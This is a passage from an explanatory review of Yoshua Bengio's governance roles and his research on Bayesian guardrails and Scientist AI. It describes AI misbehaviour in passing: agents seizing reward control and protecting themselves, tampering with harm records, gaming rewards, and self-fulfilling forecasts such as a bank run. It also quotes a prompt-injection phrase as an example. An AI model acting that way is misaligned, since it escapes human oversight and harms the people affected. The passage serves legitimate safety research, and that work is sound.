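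Critics have attacked both the panel and Bengio. A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues said in the title of a Tech Policy Press article that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". LeCun, who accused Bengio in 2023 of giving ammunition to opponents of open research, would be unlikely to accept him as a judge of whether open models are dangerous.

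Bengio handles his different roles by saying which one he is speaking in. When Transformer asked him in February 2026 about the prospects for an international agreement, he answered as a researcher and not as chair. At the UN launch he acknowledged that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions elsewhere. This is honest, and most scientists do the same, but audiences don't keep the roles apart. Lammy mentioned Bengio's chairmanship at the same meeting where Bengio was asking governments for action, and the chairmanship is one reason governments invite him to speak.

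The launch showed how hard it can be to keep evidence separate from policy recommendations, as the mandate requires. When a Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need some broader initiative, Bengio said, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Asked what would improve the evidence, he noted that the question called for a recommendation, then explained that the report highlighted the value of more independent research. Ressa made a policy recommendation when she said that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that manipulate people instead of policing individual posts.

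The text of the safety report is better evidence of neutrality than anything Bengio, its chair, says about himself, and it is considerably more cautious than he is. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent, but the report gives no such number. He asks governments to act before they have proof, while the report recognises that acting too early has real disadvantages. Its conclusion that current systems lack the abilities for loss of control is compatible with LeCun's views. The choice of contributors and reviewers also suggests that Bengio did not intend to use the report for his campaign. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, took part in the second edition, one as a senior adviser and the other as a writer. Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all reviewed drafts.

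Bengio's influence is easier to see in what the report covers than in what it concludes. He has the final say on scope, and the second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. These are close to the subjects that Gebru, Bender and others accused the pause campaign of neglecting. The decision followed a wide consultation, and the UN panel does cover most of the omitted subjects. But readers will reasonably assume that something called the International AI Safety Report covers the main dangers, and the chair's own concerns now take up a larger share of it. The choice of writers may add to this emphasis. At least six of the 24 members of the writing group work at organisations, such as Apollo Research and Forethought, that concentrate on the risks of advanced AI or similar large-scale dangers. Much of the expertise is at such organisations, so the report would be difficult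 to write without them.

Some of his staff on the safety report also work with him on other projects. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) examined why the AI summits have had little long-term influence on policy. The causes they named included the summits' informal organisation and ad hoc secretariat. Bengio was one of the 14 authors, along with Benjamin Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry from the safety report's secretariat and two members of its writing group. They know the summits unusually well, but they were publicly assessing how the summits should work while also supplying them with neutral evidence. Several people from Mila also contributed to the UN report.

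The IPCC faced this difficulty after errors in its 2007 assessment came to light and critics attacked its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, over his outside interests and public advocacy. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for a review. In 2010 the reviewers recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy that would also cover the leadership. They also wanted guidelines for leaders' public statements, because they thought straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. By that standard Bengio does too much advocacy. The UN panel requires him to disclose his interests, but this doesn't stop a co-chair from campaigning.

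On the other hand, a rule that kept campaigners out of the chair would leave few suitable candidates in AI, which isn't a problem in climate science. Few AI researchers of Bengio's standing are free of company money, and most of those who are have strong public opinions about the danger, in one direction or the other. A chair from Google or OpenAI would have a more obvious conflict of interest than he does. The UN's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since a co-chair with different concerns and 38 other members limit what he can do alone. The safety report has no such check. Its rules let the chair overrule his advisers, who can print their dissent in a footnote but can't remove a finding or restore a subject he has dropped.

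## Limiting harm with Bayesian predictions, 2023 to 2024

Laws can require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a system more capable than people. Bengio began looking for a method in the spring of 2023, while he was signing open letters. He proposed that an AI should keep track of all the plausible explanations for what it has observed, and should not act if any of them predicts serious harm. By August 2024 he and six co-authors had turned this idea into theorems and tested it in a small simulation. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a machine far more powerful than any existing computer.

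### A scientist that never experiments

In *AI Scientists*, a post of 7 May 2023, Bengio described a system modelled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. One neural network, the AI Scientist, would produce theories that explain the available data, but would have no goals and make no plans. A second, the AI Agent, would learn from the AI Scientist how to answer questions. The AI Agent would be riskier, because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, feed it sensor readings and carry out its answers.

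Bengio argued that if an AI can be useful without acting in the world, people can have the benefits without first working out how to give it the right goals. A good theory of how a cancer evades the immune system, for example, is valuable even if the machine that produced it does nothing else. He suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers could prove them safe, and admitted that his design would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

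The post also suggests a use for the AI Scientist if people build AI agents anyway. It could estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause major harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a tiny threshold set by people. This passage may be a later addition, because Bengio has revised the post since 2023 and the parts of the original preserved in a forum post, *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, are worded differently. He was working on the idea by December 2023, when he gave a talk called *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*.

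A guardrail is a separate system that estimates harm and blocks actions in this way. Bengio wanted one because safety testers can try only a limited number of questions before release, and a model may behave differently in situations they didn't think of. A guardrail examines each action in the situation where the agent proposes it.

### Bayes' rule and the best-fitting theory

Suppose the engineers at a chemical plant have opened a valve 20 times, always in winter, and nothing has gone wrong. The valve may be safe in all weather. It may be safe in the cold but certain to cause an explosion in the heat. Or it may cause an explosion one time in ten, whatever the weather. Before looking at the record, the engineers give these theories probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise such probabilities in the light of data:

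*P*(*T* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*) ÷ *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*T*) is the prior probability of theory *T*, *P*(*D* | *T*) is the probability of the data *D* if *T* is true, and *P*(*T* | *D*) is the posterior probability, the probability of *T* after taking the data into account. *P*(*D*) is the sum of *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*) over all the theories, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. The 20 safe openings were certain under the all-weather and hot-weather theories, but had a probability of only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12, under the one-in-ten theory. The posteriors are about 0.68 for the all-weather theory, 0.27 for the hot-weather theory and 0.05 for the one-in-ten theory.

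On the first hot day, a system that used only the most probable theory would put the risk of an explosion at zero, while one that averaged all three theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, would put it at about 28 per cent. More winter openings would not help distinguish the all-weather theory from the hot-weather theory, because both make the same prediction for winter.

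Bengio believes that current training methods tend to produce overconfident systems. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post of February 2024, he pointed out that training yields one network that fits the data, although many others would fit equally well and might make different predictions about something vital. Even with unlimited observations, several causal explanations can remain possible unless someone intervenes to test them, and some interventions, such as moving the sun, are impossible. Language models learn to hedge to some extent because the −log *p* penalty for confident mistakes is severe. But the penalty applies only to the training text, so it gives little protection in situations the text doesn't cover.

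Bengio also needed prior probabilities for the theories. He proposed writing each theory as a computer program and making its prior proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so simpler theories get higher priors. He hoped that the set of all programs, which contains every theory a computer could simulate, would be broad enough to include the truth.

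### Choosing a rule for blocking actions

Averaging predictions across theories is better than trusting one theory, but it can still allow a seriously dangerous action. Suppose an agent proposes an action and two theories remain. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.9, and under it the probability of harm is 0.001. Theory B has a posterior probability of 0.1, and under it the probability of harm is 0.4. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0409, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action. If theory B is true, the real risk is almost ten times the average.

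In his February post, Bengio wanted the AI to reject an action if any plausible theory predicted major harm. The formula in the post multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory and compares the product with the threshold. The products are 0.0009 for A and 0.04 for B, so this test also allows the action. It can never be stricter than averaging at the same threshold, because the average is the sum of all the products and no single product can exceed it. The threshold would have to be much lower to give the caution he described.

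Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, used the product only to choose a theory. Their guardrail selects the theory with the largest product, which is B, and blocks the action because B's own probability of harm, 0.4, is above the threshold of 0.05. They explained the reasoning with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that person. The safe course is to follow whoever predicts the most harm if the members are equally credible, and otherwise to weight each warning by how plausible the theory behind it is.

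### The theorems

The paper's simpler results apply to independent data, in which every observation comes from the same fixed process and earlier observations don't affect later ones, as with rolls of a die. Bengio and his co-authors assume a list of distinct theories, possibly infinite, that includes the true theory *T*<sub>0</sub> with a prior above zero. With probability 1, the posterior of *T*<sub>0</sub> then approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and the posteriors of all the others approach 0.

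The guarantee about harm follows from this. Let *h*(*T*, *x*) be the probability of harm that theory *T* gives for a proposed action and its circumstances, *x*, and let *T*<sub>c</sub> be the cautious theory, the one with the largest product *P*(*T* | *D*) × *h*(*T*, *x*). Then there is some number *N* such that, after at least *N* observations,

*h*(*T*<sub>0</sub>, *x*) ≤ *h*(*T*<sub>c</sub>, *x*).

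Once there is enough data for the true theory to have the largest posterior, the true risk of harm is no higher than the risk the cautious theory predicts. By definition, the cautious theory's product of posterior and predicted risk is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger, its predicted risk must be at least as high.

However, nobody knows *N*. Suppose a third theory joins A and B, with a posterior of 0.01 and a prediction of certain harm. Its product is 0.01, less than B's 0.04, so the guardrail would still use B and report a risk of 0.4. If the third theory is true, the real risk is 1 and the bound fails, because there is not yet enough data to identify the true theory. By the time the proof applies, the true theory is already the most probable one, so a system could simply use that theory. The cautious rule is mainly useful before then, when the theorem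 does not guarantee that it works.

The results for dependent data don't have this weakness. They suit agents better too, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The true theory must still have a prior above zero, but the theories no longer have to be distinct, and the truth may never win outright. Bengio and his co-authors show instead that its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. For any small number *δ*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

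*P*(*T*<sub>0</sub> | *D*) ≥ *δ* × *P*(*T*<sub>0</sub>)

at every moment, however long the data continue. If the true theory starts with a prior of 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never drops below 0.005. The proof treats 1 divided by this posterior like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had a better than 5 per cent chance of rising twentyfold, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting for the rise.

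The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posteriors have become too small. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Call the resulting set *S*. If *α* is less than *δ* × *P*(*T*<sub>0</sub>), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, for every action at every moment,

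*h*(*T*<sub>0</sub>, *x*) ≤ the largest *h*(*T*, *x*) among the theories in *S*.

In the example with A and B, a guardrail with *α* at 0.005 keeps B and blocks the action. With *α* at 0.2, it would drop B and allow the action based on A. The paper also gives a bound that needs no such set. It divides the largest product by *δ* × *P*(*T*<sub>0</sub>), which here gives 0.04 ÷ 0.005, or 8, and is useless as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

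This guarantee holds from the start, rather than after an unknown number of observations, but whoever sets *α* has to know the prior of the true theory. With Bengio's own choice of prior, it may be tiny. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, would have a prior of around 10<sup>−30</sup>. If the true theory were that short, *α* would have to be even smaller, and the guardrail would have to take into account theories that nobody would take seriously. Data would rule out many of them, but not those that, like the hot-weather theory, differ from the others only in their predictions about situations that haven't come up yet.

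### The exploding bandit

Bengio and his co-authors tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown rewards. Their version had ten arms, each described by ten features that were present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward, so there were 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible theories. An arm's average reward was the number of those features it had, and random noise changed the reward on each pull. The agent started with every theory equally probable, updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each pull and favoured the arms it expected to give high rewards.

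If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The limit was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm in a typical game, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. This imitated cases in which profit conflicts with safety. A game also ended after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocked every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games at different thresholds. One was given the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. Another used the average risk. The third and fourth used the paper's rules for independent and dependent data, respectively.

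The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 0.1, because a guardrail checks one action at a time, so the risk accumulates. If each of 25 pulls has a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93 per cent. A guardrail for an agent that takes millions of actions would need an extremely low threshold.

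The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at low thresholds, allowed many at higher ones and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. The rule for dependent data blocked few actions when *α* was near 1, and the bandit often exploded. It blocked almost everything when *α* was near 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the rule for dependent data with a low *α*, even though its assumptions did not hold in this game.

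The new rules did not clearly beat simple averaging, but the game suited averaging unusually well. The computer drew the hidden list at random from 1,024 equally likely possibilities, which is exactly what the agent assumed at the start. An agent with exactly the right prior gets reliable averages. The experiment did not test the cautious rules on the kind of agent they are meant for, one whose prior may be badly wrong.

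The dependent-data rule is meant to overestimate the true risk, and a second test measured how often it did. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives a guarantee only if *α* is below about 0.001. For larger values the rule still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When *α* was large and an action had a true risk of 0.5, the rule usually underestimated that risk, so a guardrail with a good overall record can still fail on dangerous actions.

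### GFlowNets as a way to approximate the posterior

A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to 1,024 theories but not to all possible programs, because *P*(*D*) requires a sum over every one of them. Bengio hoped to get around this with GFlowNets, networks from his group that learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a score. If the objects are theories and the score of each is *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*), a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces theories in proportion to their posteriors without calculating the sum. This is a form of amortized inference, in which a network does most of the computation during training and can then produce samples quickly.

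Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), including Bengio, applied the method to a language model with 6 billion parameters in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They treated the steps between a question and its answer as a hidden explanation, and trained the model to produce chains of reasoning in proportion to the probability the original model assigned to the question, reasoning and answer together. In one test, the model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time. It was trained on 1,000 problems and 50 worked solutions, none with more than four numbers.

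The GFlowNet version was right 95 per cent of the time on new problems with three numbers, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and 31 per cent for a common form of reinforcement learning. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, the figures were 41, 13 and 6 per cent respectively. The reinforcement-learning model had found sequences that earned high rewards but didn't use the calculator properly. This supports Bengio's argument that matching a whole distribution is safer than maximising a score, because a faulty score does less damage under the first approach.

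The result is a long way from a guardrail. The GFlowNet learned the posterior implied by the language model's own probabilities, so if the model was wrong about which reasoning leads to which answer, the posterior was wrong too. Hu and colleagues say their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and does not fix made-up facts or badly calibrated probabilities. Unlike sums, theories about the effects of a new action also often don't have answers that anyone can check.

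### Missing theories, vague harms and excessive caution

All the theorems require the true theory to be among those the system considers. The appendix to the 2024 paper shows what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system gives prior probability to only two theories, that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or that it does so 30 per cent of the time. As the tosses continue, the system becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. Bengio's answer is that the set of all programs leaves nothing out. This is mathematically sound, but a real network can represent only a small part of that set, and Bengio and colleagues list how to handle theories that explain only part of the world as an open problem.

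The approximation may also miss theories that are on the list. In the February post Bengio called this the most serious kind of error. If a network wrongly includes a theory, the guardrail may be too cautious, but if it gives a true theory almost no probability, the guardrail may be confidently wrong. Sampling from the network won't reveal the mistake, because the missing theory never comes up.

He proposed training the network to explore unfamiliar theories and having it express them in terms people can read. A theory already in the scientific literature would have a short description, because the program could refer to it, and so would get a relatively high prior. The system could then at least consider every danger that a human theory predicts. This is a reasonable goal for an assistant to scientists, but it would be less reassuring for a machine more intelligent than people, which might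 do harm in a way no one has written about.

In his August 2024 summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio replied that more computing power would bring the network's estimates closer to the true posteriors, so safety could improve as AI became more powerful. But convergence with unlimited computing power doesn't show how large the error will be with the amount a company can afford. An agent with more computing power may also become better at finding the guardrail's mistakes, a possibility the paper lists among its unsolved problems.

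*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio also co-authored, examines a related weakness. When companies train a model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier, purely predictive version. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty may not control a capable agent if the earlier version is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. Such a predictor can't rule out odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the agent may find a harmful action that the penalty hardly discourages. The guardrail instead treats uncertainty as a reason to block an action, but it must also withstand an agent's search for gaps.

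Harm is hard to define as well. The theorems treat it as something that either happens or doesn't, and they leave open where the data about it would come from. Bengio suggested describing harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or with a text like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and letting the AI consider every plausible interpretation so that it doesn't commit to one bad reading. He did not want people to label thousands of examples instead, because a network could learn the examples without learning the idea. However, rights conflict, and a guardrail that respects every plausible reading of all of them would block a great deal.

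A deeper problem is that an AI learns about harm from records. Under one theory, *H* might equal 1 when harm occurs, and under another, when someone records that harm has occurred. No data can distinguish the two theories as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory, the one about records. The paper's partial solution is to keep *α* low enough for both theories to stay in the set. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, if tampering itself is harm under the correct theory.

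AI safety researchers call a version of this difficulty eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would believe. In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum discussion of the February post, one commenter objected that the AI Scientist "does not bypass" the problem. Another doubted that solving Bayesian machine learning would work better than fine-tuning a language model to help with safety research. A co-author of the paper largely agreed with the first criticism. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, he expected readers to ask whether getting a reliable Bayesian system was the hard part, and answered, "yes, I think so".

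Even if all of this works, the guardrail may block useful work, because some simple theories that fit every observation may still classify harmless actions as harmful. The paper suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the system evidence against such theories. How useful the agent would remain is unknown. In the bandit game, the most cautious settings prevented explosions mainly by stopping the agent from playing, and a company that found its agent blocked this often would be tempted to raise the threshold.

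### Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. It proposes a general plan with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action could lead to one of them. The Bayesian guardrail is one way to carry out the plan. Its world model is a set of theories with their posteriors, its specification is the definition of harm, and its verifier is the rule that compares risk with a threshold.

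In his February post, Bengio described two ways to conclude that no plausible theory predicts too much harm. A system can search hard for such a theory and fail to find one, or it can prove mathematically that none exists. He thought a proof would be even better and said his collaborator Dalrymple was proposing to explore that approach. The 2024 guardrail relies on searching, with theorems about how well an ideal search would work. The forum post by Bengio's co-author therefore described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

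Dalrymple's approach became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple ran the programme, and Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. As director, he could influence a much larger effort than his own group's, but the programme's results are not evidence for his guardrail, since much of its work concerns formal proofs. Bengio continued his own research towards a complete system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented that system as Scientist AI.

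## The Scientist AI design and the case for its safety

Scientist AI is Bengio's plan for training a machine to give the honest probabilities of harm that the 2024 guardrail needs. He and his co-authors argued for it without equations in February 2025, revised the design in a short white paper in early 2026, and published a mathematical safety case that July. The theorem in the safety case is sound, but it depends on two quantities that nobody can compute directly.

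### The proposal of February 2025

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues argued that both stages of today's AI training can produce what Bengio now calls implicit agency, which is goal-seeking that a system learns without anyone asking for it. Even ordinary human failings, learned from human text, would be dangerous in a system that can have many copies running at once.

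Reinforcement learning can go wrong in other ways. Developers may describe the goal badly, as in Bengio's 2023 example of a climate AI that designs a virus. Even if they describe it perfectly, the agent may learn a different goal. For example, a robot trained to fetch parcels in a building where the parcels always sit beside a red door might learn to go to red doors instead, and no test in that building would reveal the difference. Michael Cohen, a co-author, had also shown with two colleagues in 2022 that an agent able to seize control of its rewards maximises them by doing so and then protecting itself. Bengio and colleagues doubted that people could bargain with such an agent, because it would keep a deal only until it was strong enough to break it.

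Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to be intelligent without having agency. Its two parts are a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a drug would help a patient, the world model would supply competing explanations of the disease, and the inference machine would weight each explanation's prediction by how plausible that explanation is.

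Scientists could use the system to speed up their research, and companies could use it as a guardrail on their agents. AI researchers could also use it to help design even more intelligent systems, a job Bengio and his co-authors thought too dangerous to leave to agents. The system would suggest experiments without carrying them out. It wouldn't need to be a reward-seeking agent to work out that a measurement is worth making if one theory gives it a 10 per cent chance of coming out positive and another gives it 90 per cent.

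Bengio and colleagues also repeated his 2024 argument that more computing power would make such a system safer, and contrasted this with experiments suggesting that current systems become more prone to deception.

### What the white paper changed

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Bengio co-wrote at LawZero, defined agency more carefully, dividing it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which come in degrees. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

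They defined goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A program trained to sort photographs of cats and dogs, with the usual penalty for each mistake, has no such preference. It acquires one if its designers double the penalty for mistakes about cats. The example shows how easily a preference can enter a system through its training.

The white paper also divides the work in a new way, between a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can be arbitrarily creative or misleading, provided that the estimator checks what it produces. Fornasiere and colleagues compared this to proof systems in computer science, in which a weak but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source.

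They then gave a simple reason for hoping that the estimator would be safe. Training starts from a network with random internal numbers, which is too disorganised to have a goal, and aims at an ideal scientist, who has no goals beyond understanding. Most of the safety case addresses the danger that the network picks up goals between these two points.

### Contextualization

LawZero's press release for the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) claims less, limiting its argument to one component, the predictor, which the white paper called the estimator.

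The predictor takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). Its target is the posterior, *P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability that Bayes' rule would give after *n* records of data. In this design, a predictor counts as honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend only on the prior, the theories it considers and the data, and never on what would happen if it gave them.

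Contextualization prepares the data by marking each record as either a fact or something that somebody said. Direct measurements, the results of computations that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is attributed to its source, with a date. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'".

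If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make those claims. The same should apply to goals. When someone writes "I don't want to die", the predictor has to explain why the person wrote it and has no reason to adopt the wish. Contextualization might also help against attacks that hide commands in a web page, because the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" only as text on the page.

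Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this process but gave no algorithm for it, and it is hard to decide what counts as a fact. They include observations from medical studies, for example, but researchers sometimes invent their data, and a fraudulent trial would then enter the training data as fact. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors will occur and want the predictor to be less certain where its data may be bad. They also require the predictor to learn only from contextualized data, so it can't start from an existing language model. Experiments that do start from one could still give some evidence about the method.

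### The explainer and the accuracy targets

If most records only show what people said, the predictor needs another way to learn what is true. A second network, the explainer, provides one by proposing unrecorded statements that might account for the records. Whenever someone has claimed *x*, the explainer must include "*x* is true" among its proposals. The predictor then gives that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data.

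Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour the truth because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is toxic, that explains the laboratory results, the warnings in several languages and the lawsuits. Without that fact, each would need a separate explanation. This is plausible for toxic compounds, but a false belief can also have a simple explanation, such as everybody copying it from the same textbook. Bengio and colleagues list the principle as an assumption to test.

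The explainer also helps answer questions. Suppose a company says in a press release that its new drug lowers blood pressure, and a doctor wants to know whether a patient will improve. The explainer proposes the statement "the drug works". The predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and puts the patient's chance of improving at 0.6 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The patient's overall chance of improving is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.32. The real system would average over several sets of proposed statements, and could show the doctor those statements along with the answer.

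They call a predictor accurate if it approaches the posterior and does not confidently misinterpret the questions people ask it. It must also show epistemic caution, which means avoiding high confidence that the evidence does not justify. They define a failure of caution with a margin *ρ*. The predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 1 − *ρ*/2 when the posterior is below 1 − *ρ*, or below *ρ*/2 when the posterior is above *ρ*. With *ρ* at 0.1, for example, it fails if it gives a probability above 95 per cent to something that the evidence makes less than 90 per cent likely.

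A proof shows that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof is a few lines long because it assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. It gives no guarantee about any particular rare question, and questions about catastrophes tend to be rare.

The argument also depends heavily on other assumptions. As in 2024, some theory available to the system must be correct, and the data must now also keep revealing more about it. The same causal mechanisms must also hold in the future as in the past. That is safe to assume for physics but less safe for a world full of very capable AI systems, because past data contain few examples of how such a world behaves.

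### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. Developers fix the dataset before training begins and do not reward the predictor for pleasing users. They also may not release several saved versions of the network and keep the one that led to the best results.

The predictor still learns about consequences. A user can ask it what will happen if a company releases a drug, or if the predictor itself publishes a certain forecast. Training penalises it when its answer differs from the posterior, but not when the outcome is bad. People may later record what happened and add it to a larger dataset for a new predictor.

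Bengio and colleagues also gave a mathematical version, which uses symmetry. If someone will toss a fair coin after training, "heads" and "tails" can be swapped everywhere, including in the predictor's answers. Consequence-invariant training must treat the swapped predictor exactly as it treated the original. A training process that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because the swap would turn a rewarded predictor into an unrewarded one. Bengio and colleagues proved that the ideal posterior has this symmetry, though a half-trained predictor usually won't.

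One of their examples shows the limits of the idea. A marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right each round, and the published forecasts affect which way it goes. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally hard towards −5. But it can hold the marker at zero, since zero is its own mirror image. Symmetry therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all. It also doesn't apply to futures that the past has already settled.

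They concede that the mathematical requirement would be difficult to check by watching what a system does, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. The plain rule is easier to check, since an auditor can read the training code, but it may be hard to follow over several generations of products. Developers will naturally drop designs that customers disliked and continue with those they liked, which slowly selects predictors for their effects.

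### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year. Depositors ignore any published forecast below 20 per cent, but at 20 per cent or above they rush to withdraw their money, which raises the bank's chance of failing to 99 per cent. The system would then be correct if it published 5 per cent, because depositors would ignore the forecast, and also if it published 99 per cent, because the forecast would cause the withdrawals.

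A developer might train a forecaster on what happens after it publishes, with the −log *p* penalty used to train language models. The average penalty is about 0.20 for publishing 5 per cent and 0.06 for publishing 99 per cent, so the forecaster does better by publishing 99 per cent and ruining the bank. It does this without being told to, because an almost certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one, and its forecast can make the event almost certain.

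Scientist AI's predictor never faces that choice in training. It is asked separately how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 5 per cent, and how likely if the forecast is 99 per cent. The right answers are 5 and 99 per cent. Training penalises any deviation from these answers and does not reward the predictor for preferring one forecast to the other or for the bank's later failure or survival. A separate program, written and audited by people, decides what to publish. It can follow an explicit rule, such as choosing the consistent forecast that does less harm, under which it would publish 5 per cent.

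In other cases, no forecast stays correct once people have read it. Suppose the government rescues any bank with a published risk of 50 per cent or more, which cuts its risk of failure to 2 per cent, while a bank with a lower published risk has an 80 per cent chance of failing. Bengio and colleagues would let the program publish a figure just under 50 per cent, which has the smallest error, or publish nothing. In either case the bank probably fails. Publishing 50 per cent would save it, but the forecast would be false. An honest forecaster will sometimes do less good than a dishonest one, and people have to decide when that is acceptable.

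The design improves safety by moving this decision out of the neural network and into code that people can read. But it depends on good answers to questions about hypothetical forecasts, and there are few records of forecasts that ruined banks. Fornasiere and colleagues described this as an open problem. One proposal in the safety case is to stage small situations in which a prediction changes the outcome, then add the results to the data.

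### The outer code and the dangerous predictor

The program that decides what to publish is part of what Bengio and his co-authors call the scaffold, or outer code. It calls the predictor, uses other tools when needed, and runs the guardrail. Its designers choose a harmful event *H* and describe it in ordinary language. One suggested example is that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down.

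Before releasing an answer, the outer code uses the predictor to estimate the probability of *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold *α* or more. If *H* is the bank's failure, publishing a forecast of 99 per cent raises the log-odds from about −2.9 to 4.6, so any sensible threshold would block it. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which was not true for the bank that only a high forecast could save.

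The same predictor gives the answers and checks them, so one that underestimates harm may let its own harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail, over the whole period of use, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with a system that never answers. With a limit of 0.69, a predictor would be dangerous if it raised the chance of *H* from 1 in 1,000 to more than about 2 in 1,000.

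They measure this increase with the ideal posterior, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A danger with no sign in the data therefore doesn't count. Small increases can also build up, as they did in the 2024 bandit game. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.05, a guardrail with *α* set to 0.1 releases all of them. If the increases add up, the chance of *H* goes from 1 in 1,000 to about 13 in 100. So Bengio and his co-authors have to assume separately that even a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would stay within *A*<sub>safe</sub>.

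### The safety bound

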